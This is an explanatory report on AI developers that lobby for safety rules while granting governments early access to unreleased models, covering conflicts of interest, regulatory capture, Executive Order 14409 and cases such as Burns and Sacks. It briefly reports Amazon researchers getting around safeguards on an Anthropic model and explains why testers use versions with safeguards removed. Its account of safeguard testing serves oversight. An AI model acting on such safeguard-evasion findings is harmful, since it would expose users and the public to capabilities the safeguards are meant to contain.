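# AI developers that lobby for safety regulation while giving governments early access to their models: conflicts of interest, regulatory capture and proposed safeguards

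## Background: lobbying for AI rules and giving governments early access

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Several of these companies both ask lawmakers for AI safety rules and give government scientists new models to examine before public release.

Drug companies also lobby, but officials must review their drugs before sale. The journalist Sanger observed in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026) that pharmaceutical companies do not get to approve their own products, while the US government has so far trusted AI companies to regulate themselves. An American frontier developer decides whether federal testers see its model early, and may at the same time be telling Congress what the law on such models should be.

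### Lobbying, advocacy and election spending

Lobbying is direct contact with legislators or officials, usually by paid staff or hired firms, to influence a law, rule or other government decision. Public advocacy is arguing for a position publicly, through essays, testimony, open letters and interviews. Election spending is money that a company, its executives or its investors give to candidates or to groups that campaign for or against them.

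Some of these activities are easier to see from outside than others. Organisations that lobby in Washington must report every quarter roughly how much money was involved and which bills or issues they worked on, but not which side they took. Public filings also show election spending, but donors can keep their names private by giving through certain non-profit groups. Advocacy is public, so it tends to get the most attention, but it may not match what a company's lobbyists ask for in meetings.

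A recent example of advocacy came late in 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it he set out five things that AI legislation needs to include, as the newsletter writer thezvi noted in *AI #197*. Companies also speak up about the testers themselves. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US government's AI testing centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre tests OpenAI's models. That request may well be good policy, and it is also a case of a company asking lawmakers to strengthen the office that examines it. (A company that wants regulation in general can still oppose a particular bill, and developers have often disagreed about particular bills.)

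### What early access consists of

Early access means that a developer lets a government body test a model before release. Testers need the developer's cooperation because most leading American models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) and sells only the use of them. A government could buy that use like any other customer, but only after release.

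Governments need no agreement with the developer to obtain an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and the US centre then assessed it, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

How much a tester can learn about a closed model depends on which version the developer shares. Before release, a developer puts safeguards on the model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and usually adding filters to catch what gets past the training. If a tester asks a model with its safeguards on how to break into a power company's network and it refuses, she learns that the safeguards held that time, but not whether the model could have done it. To find that out, she needs a version that doesn't refuse. In a May 2026 press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding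 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST confirmed that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. That wording leaves open the possibility that developers sometimes don't, and NIST did not explain who decides.

Models also keep changing until launch. At a White House meeting in August 2026, companies reportedly heard that the government would rather have models as close to public release as possible than early-stage ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Results from a late version are more useful because they describe the product that people will use, but officials then see the model close to launch, when the company has little time to change anything serious.

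The time testers get with a model varies, and little information about it is public. A June 2026 executive order allows for up to 30 days. NIST's press release does not specify a length.

Even less is public about testers' access to documents and staff. Testers who can read the training records and question the engineers, as well as probe the model's behaviour, have a chance of finding out what the company already knew. OpenAI described this fuller access in November 2026, when it signed up four private assessors. They can get model checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the researchers responsible, as IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. NIST's press release mentions "information-sharing" but gives no such list for its own testers.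 Government testers may get just as much in practice, but outsiders cannot check.

The government also takes on security obligations, because an unreleased model is among a developer's most valuable assets. According to Axios, the White House's plan for the 30-day reviews includes high-security storage, limits on which employees can access the models, and detailed logs of who does.

### The government testers

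The American testing centre has had three names in three years. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST set it up as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, following an executive order by President Joe Biden (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The order also required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. Donald Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, ending that requirement. The institute remained, but it had to rely on voluntary cooperation.

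In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He presented this as a break with the past, and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main role looked more or less the same, since it would still evaluate models, write guidance and make voluntary agreements with companies. Lutnick narrowed its focus, though, to what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

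On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. By 12 October CAISI had its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) uses that name in its report on plans to bring three of the centre's senior officials under White House supervision.

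NIST says CAISI is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, compares American systems with those of adversaries, and looks for back doors in foreign models, but it has no power to block a release. It also represents US interests abroad, "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The office that tests American companies' models therefore also has the job of resisting some of the rules those companies face overseas.

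The other main government tester in this report is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The British government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it in February 2025. Sanger describes it as far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart, which he calls a bit player in current debates about AI.

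UK AISI's size has not given it any right to see models, however. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The reasons are unclear, but one complication is that the American government now wants a say in who sees the most capable models early. Axios reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether any foreign government would qualify.

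### The voluntary agreements

Formal early access in the United States began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after public release, and for joint safety research.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI) signed in May 2026. NIST also announced that month that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not say which terms had changed. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, published in August 2026, names the same five companies as working with the centre, though it doesn't present the list as complete. Neither the article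 nor the May announcement mentions Meta.

As for the terms, NIST's summary covers the following:

- The centre can evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards, and do research with the developer.
- Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who work on AI and national security.
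- Testing can take place in classified settings.
- The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which means that the centre can point out a problem and the developer chooses what to do about it.

NIST also said it wanted the agreements to be flexible because the technology changes quickly. That seems sensible, but flexible terms are also harder for outsiders to hold the parties to. The summary does not cover whether the centre may publish a finding that the developer dislikes, or what happens if a developer launches a model before the tests are finished. The terms on these two points may matter most for judging how independent the testing is.

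### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the White House added a second route for early access, largely in response to a developer's announcement about its own model. In April, Anthropic had said it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), this alarmed some federal officials, and an administration that had wanted little to do with AI safety rules changed course.

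On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for early access.

The benchmark is a process for measuring how capable a model is at advanced cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to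 catch mistakes. The order requires consultation only within government. Because the benchmark is secret, researchers cannot tell why one model is covered and another isn't.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and it can help the government choose those partners. Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before everyone else, so the public launch may come later still. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, Anthropic had released Mythos in this staged way, first to roughly 50 organisations and then, on the day Trump signed the order, to about 200. The summary also notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and that earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90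 days.

Access under the order comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, all of which protect the developer. The order has no matching provision on what the developer must disclose or on telling the public what the testers found.

Under Section 3, the order also does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can stay out of the framework. It can also take part, receive unfavourable findings and still release the model, at least under this order. The lawyers on Mondaq doubt that participation will feel so optional in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. They seem right about the incentives, but their conclusion is a prediction, and this kind of pressure is much less predictable than a legal duty.

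The order doesn't name CAISI, and Commerce, through NIST's director, is only one of the parties the three lead departments must consult. It is therefore unclear how the new framework fits with CAISI's existing agreements, although Semafor reported that people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way.

The administration finished the framework on schedule. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News on 3 August but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies. The White House is choosing to keep it secret, since, as The Next Web pointed out, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not.

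Public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios' sources said that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither term. It leaves out open models and probably many companies with less advanced systems. Reports conflict on how much the developers saw beforehand. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, whereas Semafor's sources said that these companies had yet to see details on the morning of the 4 August briefing. Both could be true if the draft was an early one. Whether the companies reviewed a draft matters because a company that comments on one has some chance to shape the terms of its own testing.

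The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there is no sign that it has been released since.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of control, including internal controls, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to first meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

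### One company in three roles

Anthropic combined these arrangements this year. In April it said that its new model was dangerous enough to hold back, and that claim helped to produce an executive order. The order set up reviews for models like Anthropic's, and by one account Anthropic saw a draft of the terms. Meanwhile, its chief executive was publishing his views on what Congress should pass. Anthropic may have been right about the model and sincere about the law. OpenAI is in much the same position, since the centre tests its models and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

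In each case, the same company lobbies for the rules, submits its models for testing, and supplies much of the evidence officials will use to design both the rules and the tests. It is hard for officials to judge the company's models and advice impartially when they depend on it for so much of what they know.

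## What a conflict of interest is and who has one here

Critics often accuse AI companies of having a conflict of interest when they lobby for rules on their own products. In ethics the term has a narrower meaning, under which the company usually isn't the party with the conflict.

### Three definitions

Much of the discussion of conflicts of interest in medicine and research starts from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), which separates a professional's primary interest from her secondary interests. The primary interest is whatever her role obliges her to put first, such as a patient's health or the accuracy of a study. Secondary interests are other things she might want, such as money, promotion, fame or a favour for a friend. She has a conflict of interest when her circumstances tend to give a secondary interest too much influence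 over her judgement about the primary one.

Suppose a drug company pays a doctor for every patient she enrols in a trial. Her decision to enrol a patient should depend only on his health and the needs of the study, but the fee gives her another reason to do it. Thompson does not object to the fee itself. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and they cause trouble only when they have too much influence on a decision that should be based on other things.

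The philosopher Michael Davis, starting with *Conflict of Interest* (1982), emphasised judgement more. On his account, a person has a conflict when someone else relies on her judgement and she has an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable than it should be. By judgement he means decisions that take skill and knowledge and that a clerk could not make by following a rulebook.

Conflicts of interest can arise in AI testing where testers have to use judgement. A technician who runs a fixed set of questions and reports the score uses very little, but a tester who has two weeks with a new model has to decide which attacks to try, when to give up, and whether a partial success counts as dangerous. An interest in the outcome could affect any of these decisions, and someone reading the tester's report would find it hard to tell.

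In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adapted Thompson's definition in *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*, defining a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence from a secondary interest. A doctor who takes the fee but enrols only suitable patients still has a conflict, because the definition requires only a risk of influence. The committee also treated conflicts as more or less severe, depending on how likely the influence is and how much harm it could do.

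### Self-interest, bias, corruption and appearances

Self-interest becomes a conflict of interest only when a person also owes someone impartial judgement. If a buyer hires a mechanic to inspect a car and the seller has promised the mechanic a commission, she has a conflict of interest. The seller has none when he praises the car, because he doesn't owe the buyer impartial judgement.

Bias is an actual slant in someone's judgement, and it can arise even when she has nothing to gain. A tester who has believed for years that AI is overhyped may be biased without having a conflict. Davis points out that people can often correct for a bias they know about, much as they can subtract two kilos from the reading on a scale that is always two kilos too high. A conflict is harder to correct for, because people relying on the judgement don't know whether or how much the interest has affected it.

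Corruption is something a person does, such as trading a decision for a benefit. Many people have conflicts of interest and never do anything corrupt, so it is not an accusation of wrongdoing to say that an official has one. (Hiding the conflict may well be wrongdoing.)

A conflict of interest can also be merely apparent, meaning that outsiders have good reason to suspect one but would drop the suspicion if they knew all the facts. For example, an official might have sold her shares last month while her latest public disclosure still lists them. Publishing the facts resolves an apparent conflict but not a real one. In American AI testing, outsiders often can't tell whether a conflict is real or only apparent, because the government has published only a summary of its agreements with developers and has kept the framework for early access secret.

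### What a company owes lawmakers

A company that lobbies for its own benefit should not lie to lawmakers about what its models can do or hide known dangers from them. But it doesn't owe them impartiality, any more than a party to a lawsuit owes it to the other side. Lawmakers know that a lobbyist speaks for a client and can discount what she tells them. In the strict sense, then, the people with a conflict of interest are those who must judge impartially while depending on the company.

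Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns, and OpenAI's main business has the same form. This may make their advice better, but it does not oblige them to give Congress impartial advice, and their directors still answer to shareholders. A company's reputation for public spirit may even put lawmakers at more risk, because they may forget to discount its advice for self-interest.

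A company's obligations change when it accepts a role in which others rely on its judgement. An executive who sits on a government advisory board as a neutral expert owes that board impartial advice, even if she had no such duty when she lobbied it earlier.

### Who has a conflict

A developer can have a conflict of interest when it judges its own model on other people's behalf. Federal law leaves American companies to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so the public relies on their judgement, but every month of delay costs the companies money. The June 2026 executive order also lets developers help the government choose the "trusted partners" that receive a powerful model first. A developer might favour its best customers over the hospitals or utilities that most need time to prepare.

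The developer's staff owe loyalty mainly to their employer. But suppose one manager both negotiates a bill with a senator's office and decides which version of a model the government testers get. If the company has promised those testers full cooperation, they are relying on her to provide whatever would help them most. She also knows which findings would hurt the company's case in the Senate. The conflict would be smaller if a colleague with no part in the lobbying made the testing decisions.

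Government testers are the clearest case. Their primary interest is an accurate account of what a model can do. Their secondary interests include access to the next model, which developers can refuse, and perhaps a future job at one of the companies. The head of a testing centre may have a further conflict, since a director who has spent weeks on a deal with a developer has some reason to hope that the test results will support it. Chris Fall, who ran CAISI from April to July 2026, also dealt with senior Anthropic executives in June, when the Commerce Department was looking for a way to restore access to two of the company's models after restricting them, according to Politico's reporting as relayed in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*

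Officials who write the rules have a duty to use their judgement for the public, but their investments, friendships and career plans can all interfere. The president can have such conflicts too. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Washington Post reporting that the Trump family business has become increasingly intertwined with the AI boom. Trump has also kept buying and selling stocks in office, and has not put his assets in a blind trust (in which an independent manager invests the money without telling the owner how). The main federal criminal law on conflicts of interest does not cover presidents, but the ethical definitions still apply to them.

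An official's next employer can create as much of a conflict of interest as her investments. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on emerging technology, took a job at OpenAI in June 2026 (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). Such a move shows that an official working on AI policy can reasonably expect frontier developers to be among her future employers, though it does not show that the earlier advice was slanted.

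The public relies on an outside evaluator's report, so she has a conflict of interest if the developer she examines pays her and can decide whether to hire her again.

Experts who hold shares in a developer are in a similar position when lawmakers or journalists treat them as neutral. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly about the dangers of AI, told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His remark implies that a warning about very powerful AI can raise the value of the company building it, so an expert's shares might encourage her to exaggerate the danger as well as to play it down. Giving up the shares removed Coxon's financial interest, but he could still have other interests, such as his reputation, and his warning could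 still be wrong.

The government itself buys from the AI industry and promotes it while also judging it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) noted an Axios report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The NSA's director also decides which models qualify for early access under the June order. So an agency that wants the best models early helps decide which ones it may get early. No public evidence shows that this has affected a decision, but such evidence would be hard to find because the benchmark is secret.

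Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said when he gave CAISI its current name that it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in AI, which gives it a role in promotion as well as testing. Staff can do both, but the two aims may conflict when an unfavorable evaluation could cause an important American product to fail.

### The argument against the current arrangement

The worry about developers that lobby and also provide early access can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

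1. Officials base AI rules on evidence from tests of frontier models.
2. That evidence depends on access, which developers give or refuse as they like.
3. A developer gains from some rules and loses from others.
4. Therefore, the people who test the models and write the rules have a reason to please the developer.

Each step is open to challenge, including the last.

Recent events make the first premise look doubtful. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. This was one of the strongest actions any government had taken against a frontier model, yet the doubts behind it came from researchers at Amazon, not from a government test. The researchers had shown that they could get around some of Fable's safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied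 that a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

CAISI may also have had little influence at the time. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz claimed that the centre was barred from attending meetings and publishing research while non-technical offices made the decisions, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3*. The publishing ban was probably either short or incomplete, because by July the centre had published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. But NDTV noted that the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its July programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies.

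The first premise is therefore too strong. Officials do act on evidence about what models can do, but much of it comes from companies rather than the government's own tests. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos helped bring about the June order, and Amazon, which prompted the block, is both a major investor in Anthropic and a developer of competing models. CAISI may therefore have little influence on policy, which weakens the case that its conflicts distort policy, but officials still depend on the industry.

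The government's power over developers is a fair objection to the second premise. The government can download open models and buy access to closed ones after release, and in June it showed that it could take a model off the market. A company that knows this may not feel free to refuse early access, so "as they like" overstates the developers' freedom. But the power to block a model does not include a right to inspect it. A tester who buys access after launch gets the version with its safeguards on, too late to prevent early harm. The government can use threats to get better access, but that access then depends on a negotiation rather than a rule, and the company still has something to offer or withhold.

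The third premise requires only that a company care which rule wins, and few people would deny it outright. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for a federal measure against state AI laws, as Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported. Trump signed an executive order on the subject in December 2025. Many would question why the premise matters, since a company can gain from a good rule, as a maker of safe cars gains from crash tests. The gain doesn't show whether the rule is good, but a developer with that much at stake has a reason to care what officials believe about its models.

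The record seems to count against the critics' conclusion, because officials showed little sign of having a strong reason to please Anthropic. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Fortune (2026) found that no other technology company had faced such attacks from Trump administration officials, and linked the clash to Anthropic's refusal to flatter the White House. Testers also have professional reasons to be tough, since finding a serious flaw in a famous model does a lot for a researcher's reputation.

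The officials who attacked Anthropic were not the scientists who needed its next model, so one group's hostility doesn't remove the other group's dependence. An interest can also bias judgement for or against a company, so an official who wants to punish a company is no more impartial about its models than one who wants a job there. If companies that flatter the White House get better treatment, as Fortune's account suggests, developers also have reasons to please officials, and how officials treat a model may depend on more than its safety.

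People who test models and write rules therefore have several reasons, apart from the evidence, to treat a developer well or badly, which is a broader conclusion than the critics draw. These reasons create a conflict of interest under all three definitions, but they do not show that anyone has changed a test result or a rule because of it.

### Collin Burns

Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to lead CAISI in April 2026. He started on a Monday, and the White House had pushed him out by Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. The Post's unnamed sources said that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was then fighting with the administration, and that some senior White House figures had not known in advance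 that he would be chosen. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, reported that he lost the job once the White House realised where he had worked.

A Commerce Department official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still onboarding, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The department gave no reason, so the claim that Anthropic was the reason rests on two anonymous sources.

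Burns's obvious financial conflict of interest would have been Anthropic stock, but Ball, the adviser who later joined OpenAI, wrote that Burns had given up valuable stock and moved across the country to take the post. If so, he had already taken the usual step to remove that conflict. He could still have had old loyalties, friendships and the possibility of going back, which Davis's definition also covers because an interest need not be financial. These are weaker grounds for concern than shares, and they apply to much of the small group of people who know how to test frontier models.

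Recusal, or stepping aside from particular decisions, would have dealt with some of the remaining conflict of interest, since a deputy could have taken over the evaluations of Anthropic's models. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and a director who stayed out of decisions about both companies would have missed much of the centre's most important work. He would also have had trouble staying neutral on general questions, such as how to score a cyber test, because the choice of method can favour one company's model over another's.

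None of these measures would have helped if the real problem was the White House's quarrel with Anthropic. In that case, officials removed Burns, who would have judged Anthropic's models, because they associated him with the company. That would raise a question about the officials' own impartiality, which Burns could not have resolved by selling assets.

His replacement, Fall, came from government and academia and was gone within three months. The administration did not explain why. The Commerce Department then made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, the acting head, as Axios reported in July.

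### David Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the start of the second term while remaining a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He could do both because he was a special government employee, a temporary status that lets people keep a private job and its pay if they work for the government no more than 130 days in a year. In September 2025, eight members of Congress wrote to ask Sacks whether he had exceeded that limit (Senator Warren's office, 2025). They calculated that he would have reached it on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Craft Ventures said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under it.

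Federal law makes it a crime for officials, including temporary ones, to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they qualify for an exemption or get a waiver. David Sacks got two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) dated both to March 2025, whereas *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* dated the AI waiver to June. In both waivers, the White House reasoned that he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

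More is public about the crypto waiver. In a memo quoted by The Lever, White House counsel David Warrington excused Sacks from conflicts over "particular matters of general applicability" concerning digital assets. This lets him work on rules for the whole industry, rather than decisions about a single named company. According to Warren's letter to the Office of Government Ethics, on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, and the private crypto-related stakes he kept came to less than 3.8% of his total investment assets.

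That percentage is a share of Sacks's wealth, so even a small one could still be enough money to tempt a person. For someone with $1 billion invested, 3.8% would be $38 million. The public could not calculate the actual value of his holding because the White House had not released his financial disclosure form.

Michigan Public reported that, according to public documents, Sacks and Craft Ventures still held more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI after he sold holdings including Amazon, Meta and xAI. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance.

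Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. The sales made his conflict smaller and suggest that he didn't take the job just to get rich. But whether an official has a conflict depends on what he still owns, however much he has lost. The claim about the ethics office is hard to check. In her May 2025 letter, Warren wrote that it was unclear whether the office had supported the crypto waiver, which described the final decision as the White House's. Trump had fired the office's director about a month before the waiver.

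Selling everything would have removed the financial conflict, but it would have been difficult. Stakes in private start-ups have few buyers, and Sacks would also have had to give up his share in Craft Ventures' future profits, which would probably have meant leaving the firm. Recusal would have worked for decisions about a single company in his portfolio, but not for general AI policy, which was his job. The December 2025 order against state AI laws, which Sacks had pushed for, affected practically every AI company he had a stake in. The realistic choices were to sell, turn the job down, or accept the conflict openly with a waiver, and the White House chose the waiver.

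Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that he saw Sacks's judgement as a bigger problem than his conflicts of interest. Bannon may be right that an adviser with no shares could have recommended the same policies, since many people without investments also oppose state AI laws. Selling shares makes an adviser's advice easier to trust but doesn't ensure that it is good.

By Ball's account, Burns gave up his stock and lost his post within days, while Sacks kept hundreds of investments and served for more than a year. Their jobs explain some of the difference in outcomes, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models and Sacks mostly worked on policy for the whole industry. Still, under the Institute of Medicine's view of severity, a large current holding combined with wide influence over policy should be more worrying than a past job.

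Sacks gave up the AI post in March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had ended. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, where he said he could advise on a broader range of technology issues, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. If he kept his investments, they could conflict with his advice on those issues too.

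## Whether safety regulation benefits the companies that ask for it

Some critics say frontier developers ask for safety rules to hold back smaller competitors. Established companies in other industries have gained from regulation in this way, so the suspicion is reasonable. Whether it is correct for AI depends on which rules the developers have asked for and who would bear the cost of each.

### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

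Rent-seeking means trying to get income through political favours, such as a tariff or an exclusive licence, rather than by making something people want to buy. The economist Gordon Tullock described it in 1967, and Anne Krueger named it in 1974. Both stressed that society loses the time and money firms spend winning the favour, on top of any harm the favour does.

A company can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in a 1983 paper. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost per unit and $5 to that of its smaller rivals. If the rivals have to raise their prices or close, the large firm may be able to charge $3 more and earn an extra $2 on each unit it sells.

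Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained the politics of such rules in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists supported laws that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed legal competition for a day. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons and still please the bootleggers.

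The Baptists in Yandle's story sincerely supported Sunday closing, and the bootleggers profited from it without the two groups needing to cooperate. A rule can therefore have sincere supporters, enrich someone else and still be a good idea. In AI, the same company can have both motives, since its founders may believe that the technology is dangerous while its investors like what the rule would do to competitors.

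A company can also gain from a weak rule that prevents a stricter one. The weak rule doesn't harm competitors and may help them, but it gives the public less protection than the stricter rule would have.

### What the companies have supported and opposed

The first big test was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had happened. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

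Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* compared the requests that AI companies made to the Trump administration in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan. Google wanted federal preemption (a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter), voluntary evaluations and no "overbroad disclosure requirements". OpenAI offered to work voluntarily with the government on national security risks in exchange for protection from state laws. Anthropic said that companies like itself should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks.

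That summer, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed the moratorium as "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

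In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it became law. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. In its endorsement, Anthropic said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed.

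*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom with an alternative. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. Google DeepMind did not sign one until May 2026, and Meta had publicly refused to sign the European code. OpenAI's voluntary testing arrangement would therefore have spared it a binding law that still applied to some of its largest competitors, although they could have avoided the law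 in the same way.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course to SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul approved an amended version in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it and asked for a federal law.

OpenAI asked for much more in 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed his June executive order, proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre would recommend changes but could not block a model. The plan also included yearly audits, whistleblower protection, and preemption of state laws on the same risks. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) praised the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits of large developers. It described them as a basis for a national standard, but warned that further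 state laws could create a "patchwork".

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing as well as after release. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills. It acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, and NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* reported that OpenAI had lobbied against some.

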